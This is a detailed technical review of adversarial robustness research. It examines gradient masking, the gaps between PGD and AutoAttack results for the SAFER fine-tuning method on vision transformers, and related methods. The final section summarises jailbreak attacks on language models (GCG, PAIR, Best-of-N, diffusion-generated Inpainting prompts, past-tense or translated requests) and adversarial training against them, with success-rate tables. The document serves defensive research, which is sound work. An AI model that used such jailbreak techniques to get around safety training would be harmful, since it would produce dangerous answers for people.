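Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a raw score 5 higher than the wrong class. The cross-entropy gradient is proportional to the probability of the wrong class, which is $1/(1 + e^5)$, or about 0.0067. Multiplying every score by 100 changes no labels, but it reduces that probability to about $10^{-217}$, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. PGD then has no gradient to follow and leaves the image at its starting point.

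Croce and Hein found this in a published CIFAR-10 model whose gradients were zero for almost every pixel value. The model kept 79.67% accuracy under APGD-CE, the attack in AutoAttack most like ordinary PGD, but only 40.22% under the full ensemble. Dividing the model's scores by a constant made PGD much more effective.

Gradients can also mislead an attack without vanishing. An attack can succeed by lowering the correct class's score or by raising another class's score. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes cases where the gradient of one of these scores is much larger and points the wrong way. PGD follows it to an input that the model still classifies correctly, although the opposite direction would have led to a misclassification.

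Masking was once very common. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on it. Their new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. PGD-AT was one of the two that did not rely on masking. They listed five warning signs:

- One-step attacks do better than multi-step attacks.
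- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
- An attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.
- A larger limit doesn't make the attack more successful.

Athalye and colleagues warned that the five signs might not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports a counterexample, a defence that adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the signs. On a ResNet-50 with a limit of 4/255, one version raised accuracy under ten-step PGD from 50.94% to 60.60%. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.50%, lower than without the defence. The same happened with DeiT-S, on a smaller scale.

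Another way to check for masking is to compare attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) treats resistance to PGD but not to FAB, Square Attack or PGD on the DLR loss as a sign of masking. GAIR-AT, a form of adversarial training that weights some images more than others, showed this pattern, so masking can arise even in a model trained on PGD examples.

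### PGD and AutoAttack disagree on four models

SAFER has a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. The table shows how many points higher each model scored under PGD-20 than under AutoAttack.

| Model | PGD-AT with SGD | SAFER |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 4.48 | 18.38 |
| DeiT-S | 4.78 | 18.68 |
| ViT-S | 4.49 | 18.77 |
| ViT-B | 3.92 | 18.44 |
| ConViT-Tiny | 3.98 | 3.53 |
| ConViT-S | 4.01 | 6.55 |
| ConViT-B | 4.56 | 4.70 |
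| Swin-Tiny | 1.97 | 1.98 |
| Swin-S | 3.65 | 1.90 |
| Swin-B | 3.30 | 1.65 |

Some difference is normal, because AutoAttack is stronger. In Croce and Hein's tests, Mądry and colleagues' model scored 0.7 points higher under APGD-CE than under the full AutoAttack ensemble, and Rice and colleagues' model scored 3.6 points higher. For two defences whose papers had overstated their robustness by 11.5 and 23.0 points, the differences were 13.6 and 22.4 points. SAFER's 18-point difference on the DeiT and ViT models falls between these last two differences.

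The comparison is a little unfair to SAFER, since APGD-CE is usually stronger than PGD-20 and would probably have given a smaller difference. But the choice of attack can't explain why the same PGD-20 test gives differences of only 2 to 7 points on Swin and ConViT.

Gopal and colleagues argue that SAFER's AutoAttack results suggest less overfitting to PGD, the attack used in training. The AutoAttack scores did improve, but on DeiT-Tiny the gap between PGD and AutoAttack scores was twice as large with SAFER as with full-model SAM, which suggests more overfitting to PGD.

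The large differences between PGD-20 and AutoAttack scores also occur only on CIFAR-10. For the same four models trained with SAFER, PGD-20 scores were 3 to 7 points above AutoAttack scores on CIFAR-100 and less than 3 points above on Imagenette. SAFER therefore doesn't always produce large differences in DeiT and ViT models. Something about the CIFAR-10 training or testing must have been different.

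### Attacks made on other models

A transferred attack can reveal gradient masking because it doesn't use the gradients of the model under attack. In the transfer tests by Gopal and colleagues, the model under attack and the one used to build the attack presumably had the same kind of training. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies with SAFER, where each range covers attacks from the other three models.

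| Model under attack | PGD-20, direct | PGD-20, transferred | AutoAttack, direct | AutoAttack, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 68.50% | 71.80–76.21% | 50.12% | 52.28–55.91% |
| DeiT-S | 70.26% | 74.60–78.90% | 51.58% | 54.45–57.01% |
| ViT-S | 68.89% | 64.23–68.50% | 50.12% | 53.86–56.65% |
| Swin-B | 53.65% | 57.80–60.20% | 52.00% | 54.82–57.89% |

AutoAttack examples generated on DeiT-S reduced DeiT-Tiny's accuracy to 52.28%, whereas a direct PGD attack reduced it only to 68.50%. If both attacks had the same perturbation limit, PGD-20 missed adversarial examples that existed for at least 16% of the test images, despite having full access to the model. All nine AutoAttack transfers to the DeiT and ViT models reduced accuracy more than direct PGD, but none of the three transfers to Swin-B did.

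Gopal and colleagues conclude that there is no gradient masking, because the models were more accurate under transferred attacks than under direct ones. They compare direct PGD with transferred PGD, and direct AutoAttack with transferred AutoAttack. The comparison supports their conclusion for DeiT-Tiny, DeiT-S and Swin-B. Direct PGD was always stronger than transferred PGD, so the gradients were of some use to the attack.

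For ViT-S, all three PGD transfers left lower accuracy than the direct attack, and the transfer from DeiT-S left it 4.66 points lower. A like-for-like comparison could also miss partial masking, where the gradients still help PGD but lead it to only some of the adversarial examples. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) suggests that high white-box accuracy with only fair black-box accuracy can indicate a mixture of masking and real robustness.

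Their other argument is that longer attacks did no better. For DeiT-Tiny, accuracy was 68.50% after 20 steps, 68.12% after 50 and 68.04% after 100. This rules out the possibility that PGD just needed more steps. But Croce and Hein point out that PGD's loss usually levels off after a few steps, so the number of steps is a misleading measure of an attack's strength. Extra steps won't help if the gradients point the wrong way.

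Results with larger limits are more informative. PGD-20 reduced SAFER's accuracy on DeiT-Tiny to 53.79% with a limit of 0.05 and to 50.19% with a limit of 0.07. Even at 0.07, PGD-20 was no more effective than AutoAttack at 0.03. On ViT-S, with the same two limits, PGD-20 was less effective, leaving accuracy at 51.82% compared with 50.12% for AutoAttack.

### Masking doesn't explain everything

Masked gradients in the DeiT and ViT models do not appear to be the only problem. If they were, PGD would work normally against other models, and the examples it made there would transfer normally. PGD-20 and AutoAttack are almost equally effective against Swin-B, leaving accuracy at 53.65% and 52.00%. But when examples made on Swin-B, without using DeiT-Tiny's gradients, were tested on DeiT-Tiny, PGD left accuracy at 76.21% and AutoAttack at 55.91%.

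The difference between PGD and AutoAttack seems to depend on which model is under attack, not on where the examples came from. The DeiT and ViT models may have learned to resist the kind of change that PGD makes, which would be a form of overfitting to the attack. Or the PGD tests on them may have been weaker than described, for example because of a mistake in the perturbation limit or in how the images were scaled. A testing mistake would also explain why random layers did so well under PGD alone.

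Separate results for AutoAttack's four attacks would help decide between these explanations. If APGD-CE alone cut DeiT-Tiny's accuracy to about 50%, the PGD-20 test was probably faulty. If accuracy stayed near 68% under APGD-CE and fell under the targeted DLR attack, masking of the cross-entropy loss would be more likely. Gopal and colleagues give only the combined figure. Their paper has no link to code or trained models, so anyone running this test would have to retrain the models.

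### Other figures that don't fit

In seven entries of the main results, accuracy is higher under AutoAttack than under PGD-20. This should hardly ever happen at the same perturbation limit, because AutoAttack includes a stronger version of PGD. Five of the seven entries are for ConViT-S, which had 38.65% accuracy under PGD-20 and 45.02% under AutoAttack when trained with SAM on CIFAR-10. Only one entry involves SAFER. Adding it to another training method for DeiT-Tiny on Imagenette gave 50.80% under PGD-20 and 56.38% under AutoAttack.

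The results for FAB could matter more. In a separate test by Gopal and colleagues, FAB alone left DeiT-Tiny with only 28.15% accuracy with SAFER and 24.79% with full-model SAM. FAB is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, so the AutoAttack figures of 50.12% and 45.12% would be impossible if the separate test also used a limit of 0.03. Gopal and colleagues don't state the limit for that test, so it may have been larger.

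Accuracy also fell surprisingly far under ℓ2 attacks with a radius of 0.03, from a clean figure of 77.12% to 56.79% for full-model SAM and from 82.36% to 69.12% for SAFER. An attack this weak should leave accuracy close to the clean figure. The usual ℓ2 limit for CIFAR-10 is about 17 times larger, and a change of length 0.03 spread evenly over a CIFAR image would alter each pixel value by only about 0.0005. Such a change can't move any single value by more than 0.03, so every change the ℓ2 attack permits is also permitted under the ℓ∞ limit.

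The reported figures also don't fit well if the limit of 0.03 applies to the ℓ2 distance divided by the square root of the number of pixel values, which some researchers use to measure the typical change per value. An attacker could then make every change that the ℓ∞ attacker could, and more, so a good attack would leave no more accuracy than the ℓ∞ attack did. The reported accuracy under the ℓ2 attack is slightly higher.

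Several smaller figures look like copying errors:

- Swin-B's clean accuracy with SAFER is 86.78% in the main results and 86.52% in the test of fixed layers. The second figure is also Swin-S's clean accuracy.
- Swin-B's AutoAttack accuracy with random layers is 44.38%, the same as Mo and colleagues' published figure for Swin-B trained with ARD alone. This could be a coincidence.
- RiFT's robust accuracy on ResNet-18 is 54.65%, exactly one point higher than Zhu and colleagues reported in the original paper, although the attack there had ten steps instead of 20.

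These make it harder to treat a difference of a point or two as meaningful, but none of them affects the main results for DeiT-Tiny.

### Which figures to rely on

The AutoAttack figures are the best available estimate. Every successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but an attack can also miss examples, so the lower figure is closer to the truth as long as both tests used the same limit. This is an inference from the published tables, not from new tests of the models.

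On this reading, SAFER improved DeiT-Tiny's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 5 points over full-model SAM and about 4 points over ARD with PRM. The gain is well above the sampling error from 10,000 test images. SAFER also leads by 3.36 points under FAB, although FAB's limit is uncertain. The 14-point gain under PGD-20 should not count as a measure of general robustness.

The same caution applies to results that have only PGD scores, such as the 22.21-point lead over CLAT that Gopal and colleagues report for SAFER on DeiT-Tiny. If randomly chosen layers can raise the PGD-20 score by 11 points with almost no gain under AutoAttack, much of that lead may not reflect real robustness.

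SAFER's PGD figures also look too high compared with a separate experiment on ViT-B. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, adversarially trained a ViT-B with two-pixel patches for 1,000 epochs. Trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images, the model reached 56.85% under 40-step PGD at 8/255. It exceeded 71% only when at least half of its training data were generated images, drawn from a pool of 50 million. SAFER's ViT-B supposedly reached 71.95% under PGD-20 without generated data. Its AutoAttack score of 53.51% is much closer to what one would expect. This is only a rough check, because the two training procedures differ in many ways.

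### Comparison with the RobustBench leaders

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests robust models with AutoAttack. According to *RobustBench* (2020), it also uses outside evaluations that adapt the attack to the model. One listed model's accuracy fell from 71.28% under AutoAttack to 64.20% under one of these, so even AutoAttack accuracy is only an upper limit on a model's true robust accuracy.

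RobustBench doesn't list SAFER. Its leading CIFAR-10 model, a very large convolutional network trained on 300 million extra synthetic images, has 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. The best transformer on the list, an XCiT, has 57.58%. Wu, Song and colleagues trained a ViT-L that beat both, reaching 74.97% under AutoAttack after 10,000 epochs with generated images.

SAFER used no synthetic data and much less computation than the leaders, so comparing it with them isn't quite fair. But models on the list trained without extra data also match or beat it. SAFER's best AutoAttack score on CIFAR-10 is 53.51%, from a ViT-B tested at a slightly easier limit. Among large convolutional networks, Rice and colleagues' early-stopped PGD-AT model scores 53.42% and a model trained with AWP scores 56.17%. Even a ResNet-18, which is much smaller than ViT-B, has reached 52.48%.

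## Do the gains carry over to other image models, datasets and attacks?

Under AutoAttack, SAFER beat every competing method in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset tested by Gopal and colleagues, who designed it, usually by one to four points. Nobody else seems to have tested SAFER, though the closest work by other researchers supports parts of the idea, especially the claim that some layers are much sharper than others.

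### Ten transformers and three datasets

The table compares SAFER's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 with that of the best rival, excluding rivals that include SAFER. The last two columns give SAFER's lead over the best rival, in points, on the other two datasets.

| Model | Best rival on CIFAR-10 | Rival | SAFER | Lead | CIFAR-100 lead | Imagenette lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | ARD + PRM | 45.99% | 50.12% | 4.13 | 3.65 | 2.68 |
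| DeiT-S | ARD + PRM | 48.34% | 51.58% | 3.24 | 5.67 | 1.40 |
| ViT-S | SAM, all layers | 48.11% | 50.12% | 2.01 | −0.02 | 1.57 |
| ViT-B | SAM, all layers | 51.84% | 53.51% | 1.67 | 2.77 | 0.74 |
| ConViT-Tiny | ARD + PRM | 45.42% | 48.19% | 2.77 | 1.60 | 2.57 |
| ConViT-S | ARD + PRM | 48.85% | 50.00% | 1.15 | 1.07 | 1.71 |
| ConViT-B | ARD + PRM | 49.33% | 51.51% | 2.18 | 1.21 | 1.64 |
| Swin-Tiny | SGD, all layers | 45.98% | 49.01% | 3.03 | 1.16 | 0.89 |
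| Swin-S | SAM, all layers | 47.25% | 50.10% | 2.85 | 1.19 | 1.90 |
| Swin-B | Tian and colleagues | 50.10% | 52.00% | 1.90 | 1.13 | 1.48 |

SAFER led in 29 of 30 comparisons, and its average lead was 2.5 points on CIFAR-10, 1.9 on CIFAR-100 and 1.7 on Imagenette. The exception was ViT-S on CIFAR-100, where SAFER scored 25.50% and full-model SAM scored 25.52%. A single lead of about one point could easily be due to the choice of test images, but chance is unlikely to explain all 29.

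Four of the models (ConViT-Tiny, ConViT-B, Swin-Tiny and Swin-B) have no full-model SAM result, so for these we can't tell how much of the lead comes from choosing layers and how much from SAM. There is also no comparison with AWP, an obvious rival method.

Gopal and colleagues also added SAFER to a training method by Tian and colleagues. This raised AutoAttack accuracy by 1.0 to 5.7 points for both DeiT-Tiny and Swin-B on all three datasets.

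The Imagenette results are the least certain. The version of the dataset used has only 500 validation images, so the standard error at 70% accuracy is about two points, larger than most of the leads. With 500 images, every accuracy should be a multiple of 0.2%. All the figures for SGD and for ARD with PRM are, but SAFER's are not (67.88% for DeiT-Tiny, for example). SAFER's figures may be averages over runs or batches, or the test images may have differed.

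### LoRA, DoRA and a larger model

Gopal and colleagues also combined SAFER with LoRA and with DoRA, a variant of LoRA that splits each weight matrix into a size and a direction and applies the low-rank change only to the direction. They report only PGD-20 accuracy for these experiments, which appears to overstate SAFER's benefit for several models. These are the CIFAR-10 results.

| Model | Weight updates | SGD | SAM | SAFER | SAFER's lead over SAM |
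|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | Ordinary | 48.10% | 54.45% | 68.50% | 14.05 |
| DeiT-Tiny | LoRA | 40.23% | 51.45% | 63.50% | 12.05 |
| DeiT-Tiny | DoRA | 42.86% | 53.82% | 65.55% | 11.73 |
| ViT-B | Ordinary | 52.98% | 53.63% | 71.95% | 18.32 |
| ViT-B | LoRA | 60.70% | 65.10% | 70.20% | 5.10 |
| ViT-B | DoRA | 61.50% | 66.10% | 71.30% | 5.20 |
| ViT-L | Ordinary | 55.41% | 68.58% | 70.42% | 1.84 |
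| ViT-L | LoRA | 48.84% | 67.22% | 68.42% | 1.20 |
| ViT-L | DoRA | 50.23% | 68.34% | 69.92% | 1.58 |

SAFER came first in every row, but its lead over SAM nearly disappeared on ViT-L, the largest model. This doesn't fit the paper's explanation that SAM becomes less effective as models grow and that SAFER solves the problem. On ViT-L, SAM alone improved on SGD by 13 points. SAFER's leads under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 also shrink as models grow in the DeiT, ViT and Swin families, though not in ConViT.

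Some of the adapter results look odd. With SGD, LoRA made ViT-B almost eight points more robust than ordinary training did, but DeiT-Tiny eight points less robust. Wang and colleagues found LoRA slightly worse than full training on ViT-B, at 41.58% against 43.60% under PGD-20.

The ViT-L results labelled "Imagenette" may be for CIFAR-100. With SGD, they show 55.21% clean accuracy and 30.15% robust accuracy. These figures are close to ViT-B's results on CIFAR-100 (55.22% and 29.31%) and far below its results on Imagenette (93.40% and 68.80%).

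### Other kinds of attack

A model trained to resist PGD may still be vulnerable to attacks that change images differently. Gopal and colleagues therefore tested two models with StAdv, which bends the image slightly instead of altering its colours, and with an attack they call PIXEL. This is probably Pixle, a pixel-rearranging attack they also used to test CLAT. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy.

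| Attack | DeiT-Tiny, SAM | DeiT-Tiny, SAFER | ViT-S, SAM | ViT-S, SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 45.12% | 50.12% | 48.11% | 50.12% |
| FAB | 24.79% | 28.15% | 26.52% | 29.13% |
| StAdv | 19.60% | 23.45% | 20.21% | 24.75% |
| PIXEL | 7.30% | 8.70% | 8.40% | 9.90% |

SAFER leads by 1.4 to 5.0 points throughout, far less than its lead of 14 to 17 points under PGD-20. The results for StAdv and PIXEL are encouraging because neither model trained on that kind of change. But the protection is weak in absolute terms, as PIXEL fooled the SAFER models on more than 90% of images.

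The SAFER paper doesn't give the settings for StAdv or PIXEL, which makes the low scores hard to interpret. In their CLAT experiments, Gopal and colleagues report that a DenseNet-121 with ordinary adversarial training kept 48.50% accuracy under StAdv. Either DeiT-Tiny is much more vulnerable to StAdv, or the SAFER test used a stronger version of the attack.

SAFER also did better than PGD-AT using SGD against transferred AutoAttack examples. Gopal and colleagues compared the two methods on four models, attacking each model with examples made on the other three. SAFER led in all 24 comparisons on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, by 1.3 to 5.2 points. However, they attacked each method's models with examples made on models trained with that same method, so the two methods were not tested on the same images.

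### Do the chosen layers carry over too?

SAFER could work on many models even if each one needed different layers. The results above support using the same selection procedure on other models and datasets, but they don't show whether layers selected for one model or dataset can be reused for another.

Gopal and colleagues rank the five sharpest layers in each of three transformers after ordinary adversarial training. The lists look very different from model to model.

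| Model | Top five on CIFAR-10 | Difference on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 11, 10, 13, 8, 16 | None |
| ViT-S | 5, 9, 14, 20, 25 | Layer 15 replaces layer 14 |
| Swin-B | 4, 15, 32, 46, 50 | Layer 16 replaces layer 15 |

DeiT-Tiny and ViT-S both have 36 layers to choose from, but their top fives have no layer in common, so a list from one would be useless for the other. A ranking for DeiT-S would help, because it has the same design and size as ViT-S but different pre-training. If the two rankings match, the architecture probably determines which layers are sharp, as Gopal and colleagues suspect.

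The rankings barely change between datasets. Thirteen of the 15 layers are the same on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the other two move by one place in the network. The change in Swin-B could still matter because it affects the second-sharpest layer, which SAFER would normally train.

CLAT's layer rankings are less stable across datasets than Gopal and colleagues suggest when they call them "near-identical". For their six convolutional networks, only 13 of the 30 top-five layers are the same on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. CLAT trains only one layer each in ResNet-18 and VGG-19, and in both networks the top-ranked layer differs between the datasets.

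The stable SAFER rankings describe only the start of fine-tuning. Reselecting the layers later improved accuracy, but the paper doesn't list the later choices. It also doesn't report the direct test, choosing layers on one dataset and training them on another.

The choice of attack seems less important. In each of three networks, CLAT selected the same five layers with PGD as with AutoAttack. Wang and colleagues, who select individual weights, found that 84% of the weights chosen with PGD-20 were also chosen with AutoAttack. SAFER has no similar check.

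### RiFT and CLAT on transformers

Gopal and colleagues argue that transformers need their own way of selecting layers, because earlier methods make them less robust. Their evidence is this comparison on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20.

| Network | PGD-AT | RiFT | CLAT | SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | 57.40% | 55.01% | 57.11% | 59.02% |
| ResNet-18 | 53.63% | 54.65% | 55.37% | 56.98% |
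| DeiT-Tiny | 48.10% | 44.32% | 46.29% | 68.50% |
| ViT-S | 50.86% | 45.93% | 46.12% | 68.89% |

Both RiFT and CLAT fall below plain adversarial training on the two transformers. SAFER also leads on the convolutional networks, but by a much smaller margin than on the transformers. The 57.40% for plain adversarial training on WideResNet-34-10 may be a misprint, since the CLAT and RiFT papers both give 55.40%. If 55.40% is correct, CLAT would improve on plain adversarial training for both convolutional networks.

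The RiFT results are a doubtful test of the method. RiFT's last step, as Zhu and colleagues designed it, should limit any loss of robust accuracy to 0.1 points, but here RiFT lost 3.78 points on DeiT-Tiny and 4.93 on ViT-S. Gopal and colleagues may have left out that step or started RiFT from a less robust model than the one in the PGD-AT column. The comparison also omits clean accuracy, which RiFT is designed to improve.

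CLAT has no such safeguard, so its losses are more plausible. The version of the CLAT paper published at the ICML conference has no transformer results that might contradict them. In it, Gopal and colleagues derived an alternative, curvature-based measure for models such as vision transformers, but left testing it to future work. A fair comparison on transformers would use CLAT with that measure and report AutoAttack accuracy.

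### Selective training by another group

SAFT, by Wang and colleagues, is the closest independent test of selective adversarial training, although it selects individual weights and does not use SAM. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 for three training losses, including MART, which puts more emphasis on images the model gets wrong.

| Model and dataset | Loss | All weights | SAFT | LoRA |
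|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | PGD-AT | 41.16% | 41.61% | 38.63% |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10 | PGD-AT | 40.53% | 38.47% | 34.97% |
| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | PGD-AT | 35.92% | 33.20% | 29.85% |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-100 | PGD-AT | 22.58% | 21.80% | 19.76% |
| ViT-B, TinyImageNet | PGD-AT | 14.92% | 14.34% | 4.89% |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 41.38% | 41.04% | 38.00% |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | MART | 44.73% | 40.50% | 38.00% |

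SAFT beat LoRA every time, but it beat full training only once, by less than half a point. Training a small, well-chosen part of a transformer can therefore preserve most of its robustness, but these results give little reason to expect an improvement over full training. SAFER might still achieve one because, unlike SAFT, it uses SAM, reselects its layers, and first trains the whole model adversarially.

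SAFT was more robust than full training on images from outside the training dataset. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected to resemble CIFAR-10, its accuracy under PGD-20 was 28.20%, compared with 25.05% for full training. On badly corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the figures were 27.86% and 25.21%. SAFT's clean accuracy was lower in both cases. Freezing most weights may help a model stay robust on unfamiliar images, though there are no AutoAttack results to confirm this.

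### GRACE: more perturbation for the sharper layers

*The Geometry of Robustness*, by researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposes a related method called GRACE for fine-tuning CLIP. Like SAFER with SAM, GRACE perturbs the weights of sharper layers more, but it does so less crudely and lets the other layers keep learning.

**LoRA.** GRACE trains a LoRA addition in every adapted layer.

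**Layer-wise weight perturbation.** During training, GRACE temporarily adds a second low-rank change that raises the loss. A layer's weights become

$$W_{\text{pert}} = W_0 + BA + B'A',$$

where $W_0$ is the original matrix, $BA$ is the LoRA update and $B'A'$ is the perturbation. The model then learns to classify adversarial images correctly despite the perturbation, much as in AWP. A sharper layer gets a perturbation of higher rank, which can move its weights in more directions. The maximum rank is 4, and the flattest layers get none.

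**Feature alignment.** Each image gives three feature vectors: one for the clean image, one for the attacked image and one computed with perturbed model weights. GRACE adds a penalty equal to the volume of the slanted box that these vectors span. If all three have length 1 and each pair has a cosine similarity of $c$, the volume is $(1-c)\sqrt{1+2c}$, which is 0.71 for $c = 0.5$ and 0.17 for $c = 0.9$. The volume is also zero whenever two of the vectors are identical, however far away the third is, so the penalty can be zero without all three being aligned.

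GRACE decides which layers are sharp by squaring the batch gradient for each weight and averaging the results over the layer. Like SAFER's score, this uses gradients in place of curvature, but it adjusts for layer size, so a small layer with very sensitive weights can outrank a large one.

*The Geometry of Robustness* also measured curvature more directly, using the gradient's response to random changes in the weights. Average curvature per weight varied more than tenfold between layers. In CLIP's ViT-B/32 (a ViT-B with 32-pixel patches), it was highest in blocks 4 to 8, counting from 0 to 11. During training, GRACE's gradient-based score assigned perturbations to blocks 4 to 9, with the highest rank in block 8, which also had the highest curvature. So gradients can identify roughly the right part of a transformer, at least when the score adjusts for size, but SAFER's ranking has not been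 checked against curvature in this way.

### GRACE's results on ImageNet

The main experiments used ViT-B/32, fine-tuned on all of ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 4/255. In the table, "shifted" is the average over three variants of ImageNet that include sketches and artistic renditions, and "other" is the average over eight datasets the model was not trained on. PMG-AFT, a method from Wang, Zhang and colleagues, keeps CLIP's predictions close to those of the original model. TeCoA is an earlier form of adversarial fine-tuning for CLIP.

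| Method | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | Shifted, clean | Shifted, attacked | Other, clean | Other, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unchanged | 63.35% | 0.00% | 55.58% | 0.00% | 59.31% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.86% | 0.00% | 55.98% | 0.00% | 57.21% | 0.00% |
| TeCoA | 52.54% | 24.40% | 37.18% | 17.26% | 38.75% | 20.78% |
| PMG-AFT | 58.20% | 26.80% | 41.63% | 18.87% | 45.18% | 22.00% |
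| GRACE | 74.21% | 25.44% | 54.41% | 20.55% | 59.61% | 21.10% |

GRACE's main advantage is its accuracy on clean images. On ImageNet, it was 16 points more accurate than PMG-AFT on clean images and 1.4 points less accurate under attack. Results were similar with smaller patches (ViT-B/16). GRACE reached 82.30% accuracy on clean images and 32.40% under attack, compared with 68.50% and 33.60% for PMG-AFT.

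These scores come from APGD-CE alone, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, and the full set would probably lower them. This matters here because GRACE's clean accuracy is within a point of ordinary fine-tuning, and adversarial training usually reduces clean accuracy by more than that.

Two experiments without the feature penalty isolate the effect of treating layers differently. Using the same kind of weight perturbation in all layers gave an average adversarial score of 17.2, and adapting its rank to each layer raised this to 22.2. However, a quarter of the score is accuracy on naturally difficult photographs with no attack, and even unprotected CLIP scores 8.8, so the five-point difference isn't purely a gain in robustness.

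The second experiment gave a clearer result. *The Geometry of Robustness* varied how sharp a layer had to be before it was perturbed, and found that concentrating the perturbation in the sharpest layers worked better than spreading it more widely. Accuracy under attack on ImageNet rose from 20.90% with the threshold at the 40th percentile to 23.40% at the 60th and 25.44% at the 80th, which perturbed the fewest layers. Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

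This supports the part of SAFER that applies SAM where the loss is sharpest. It doesn't test the other part, freezing the remaining layers, because GRACE keeps training every LoRA addition. The experiments also don't compare the best and last checkpoints, so they can't show whether the sharp layers caused robust overfitting. Low sharpness alone doesn't explain GRACE's success, because the largest curvature was 1.6 for GRACE and 1.8 for TeCoA, although their clean accuracies differ by almost 22 points.

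### The main gaps in the evidence

Full ImageNet is the most important dataset that SAFER has not been tested on. Imagenette is much easier, and SAFER's leads on CIFAR-100 were mostly close to one point. The gains may still carry over to ImageNet, because Gopal and colleagues found that CLAT raised PGD-20 accuracy there by 2.5 to 3.7 points for three convolutional networks.

Evidence on large pre-trained models is also limited. SAFER's only results on ViT-L, which has roughly 300 million weights, are for PGD-20, and its lead over SAM was small. Nobody has published results for SAFER on CLIP or a similar general-purpose model, where fine-tuning also has to preserve what the model can already do on other datasets.

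No independent replication appears to exist. A useful one could start with DeiT-Tiny on CIFAR-10, which takes little compute to train, and compare SAFER with full-model SAM, AWP and early stopping under AutoAttack. It could also test whether freezing the unselected layers helps, by adding a version that applies SAM to the selected layers and trains the rest as usual.

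## Does the approach work for language models?

Nobody appears to have published a test of SAFER, or any other layer-selective form of SAM, in adversarial training of a language model. Experiments that test the two ideas separately give the approach modest support. Training a small share of the weights can recover much of the benefit of full training against misspelled text, and applying SAM to a few neurons makes safety training carry over slightly better to unfamiliar requests. Language models do overfit to the attacks used in training, often resisting those attacks but failing against others.

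### What changes with text

An attacker can alter an image by making a pixel slightly brighter, but text doesn't allow such small changes. Language models read text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and swapping one token for another is always a discrete change, so a gradient is only a rough guide to which swap might work. Some training methods search through real tokens anyway, which is slow. Others let the attack change the vectors inside the model, where PGD-style steps work much as they do on pixels, although the resulting vectors may not correspond to any text.

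There is no standard limit like 8/255 either, because a paraphrase can change every token and keep the meaning.

A successful attack can also mean something different for language models. An attack on a text classifier still succeeds by causing a wrong label, but an attack on a chatbot succeeds when the model gives a harmful answer to a request it should refuse. Researchers usually use another model to judge the answers, and they report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. A chatbot that refused every request would score 0%, so a fair test also checks whether it answers harmless ones.

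### Resisting one attack and failing another

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) tested several adversarially trained versions of Llama3-8B on 100 harmful requests. CAT trains against changes to the token vectors, LAT against changes deeper in the model, and MixAT against a mixture of real-token and vector attacks. The table gives attack success rates (lower is better), except in the last column, which gives the score on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

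| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

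CAT, LAT and MixAT kept the success rate of GCG, which appends a string of tokens to the request, below 10%. Inpainting, which uses natural-sounding prompts from a diffusion language model, still succeeded on at least 77% of requests. Results were similar on Qwen2.5-14B, where Inpainting succeeded on 92% of requests against CAT and 75% against MixAT. CAT did help against two other attacks, PAIR and Best-of-N. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) likewise describes PGD-style training as often helping against several families of attack, with some loss of effectiveness.

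Hu and colleagues blame the training data, because a small, fixed set of harmful prompts can't cover all the ways people might phrase a request. Models sometimes comply when someone puts a refused request in the past tense or in another language. Their remedy, DAT, uses a diffusion language model to write 1,000 prompts that could plausibly lead to each harmful answer. DAT keeps the 16 most effective prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours and applies CAT to them.

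Inpainting generated DAT's training prompts, so DAT's result against it doesn't show resistance to a new attack. Training on those prompts without CAT gave good resistance to Inpainting but almost none to Best-of-N, so each kind of training mainly protected against its own kind of attack. PAIR is a fairer test of DAT against CAT because neither used it in training. It succeeded on 8% of requests with DAT and 13% with CAT. On Qwen2.5-14B, the rates were 0% and 14%, respectively. The main comparison doesn't include past-tense or translated requests.

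Hu and colleagues also prove a bound. If the loss is never larger than $M$ and the diffusion model's prompts differ from real ones by an average of $\varepsilon$, then

$$|\text{risk on real prompts} - \text{risk on generated prompts}| \le 2M\varepsilon.$$

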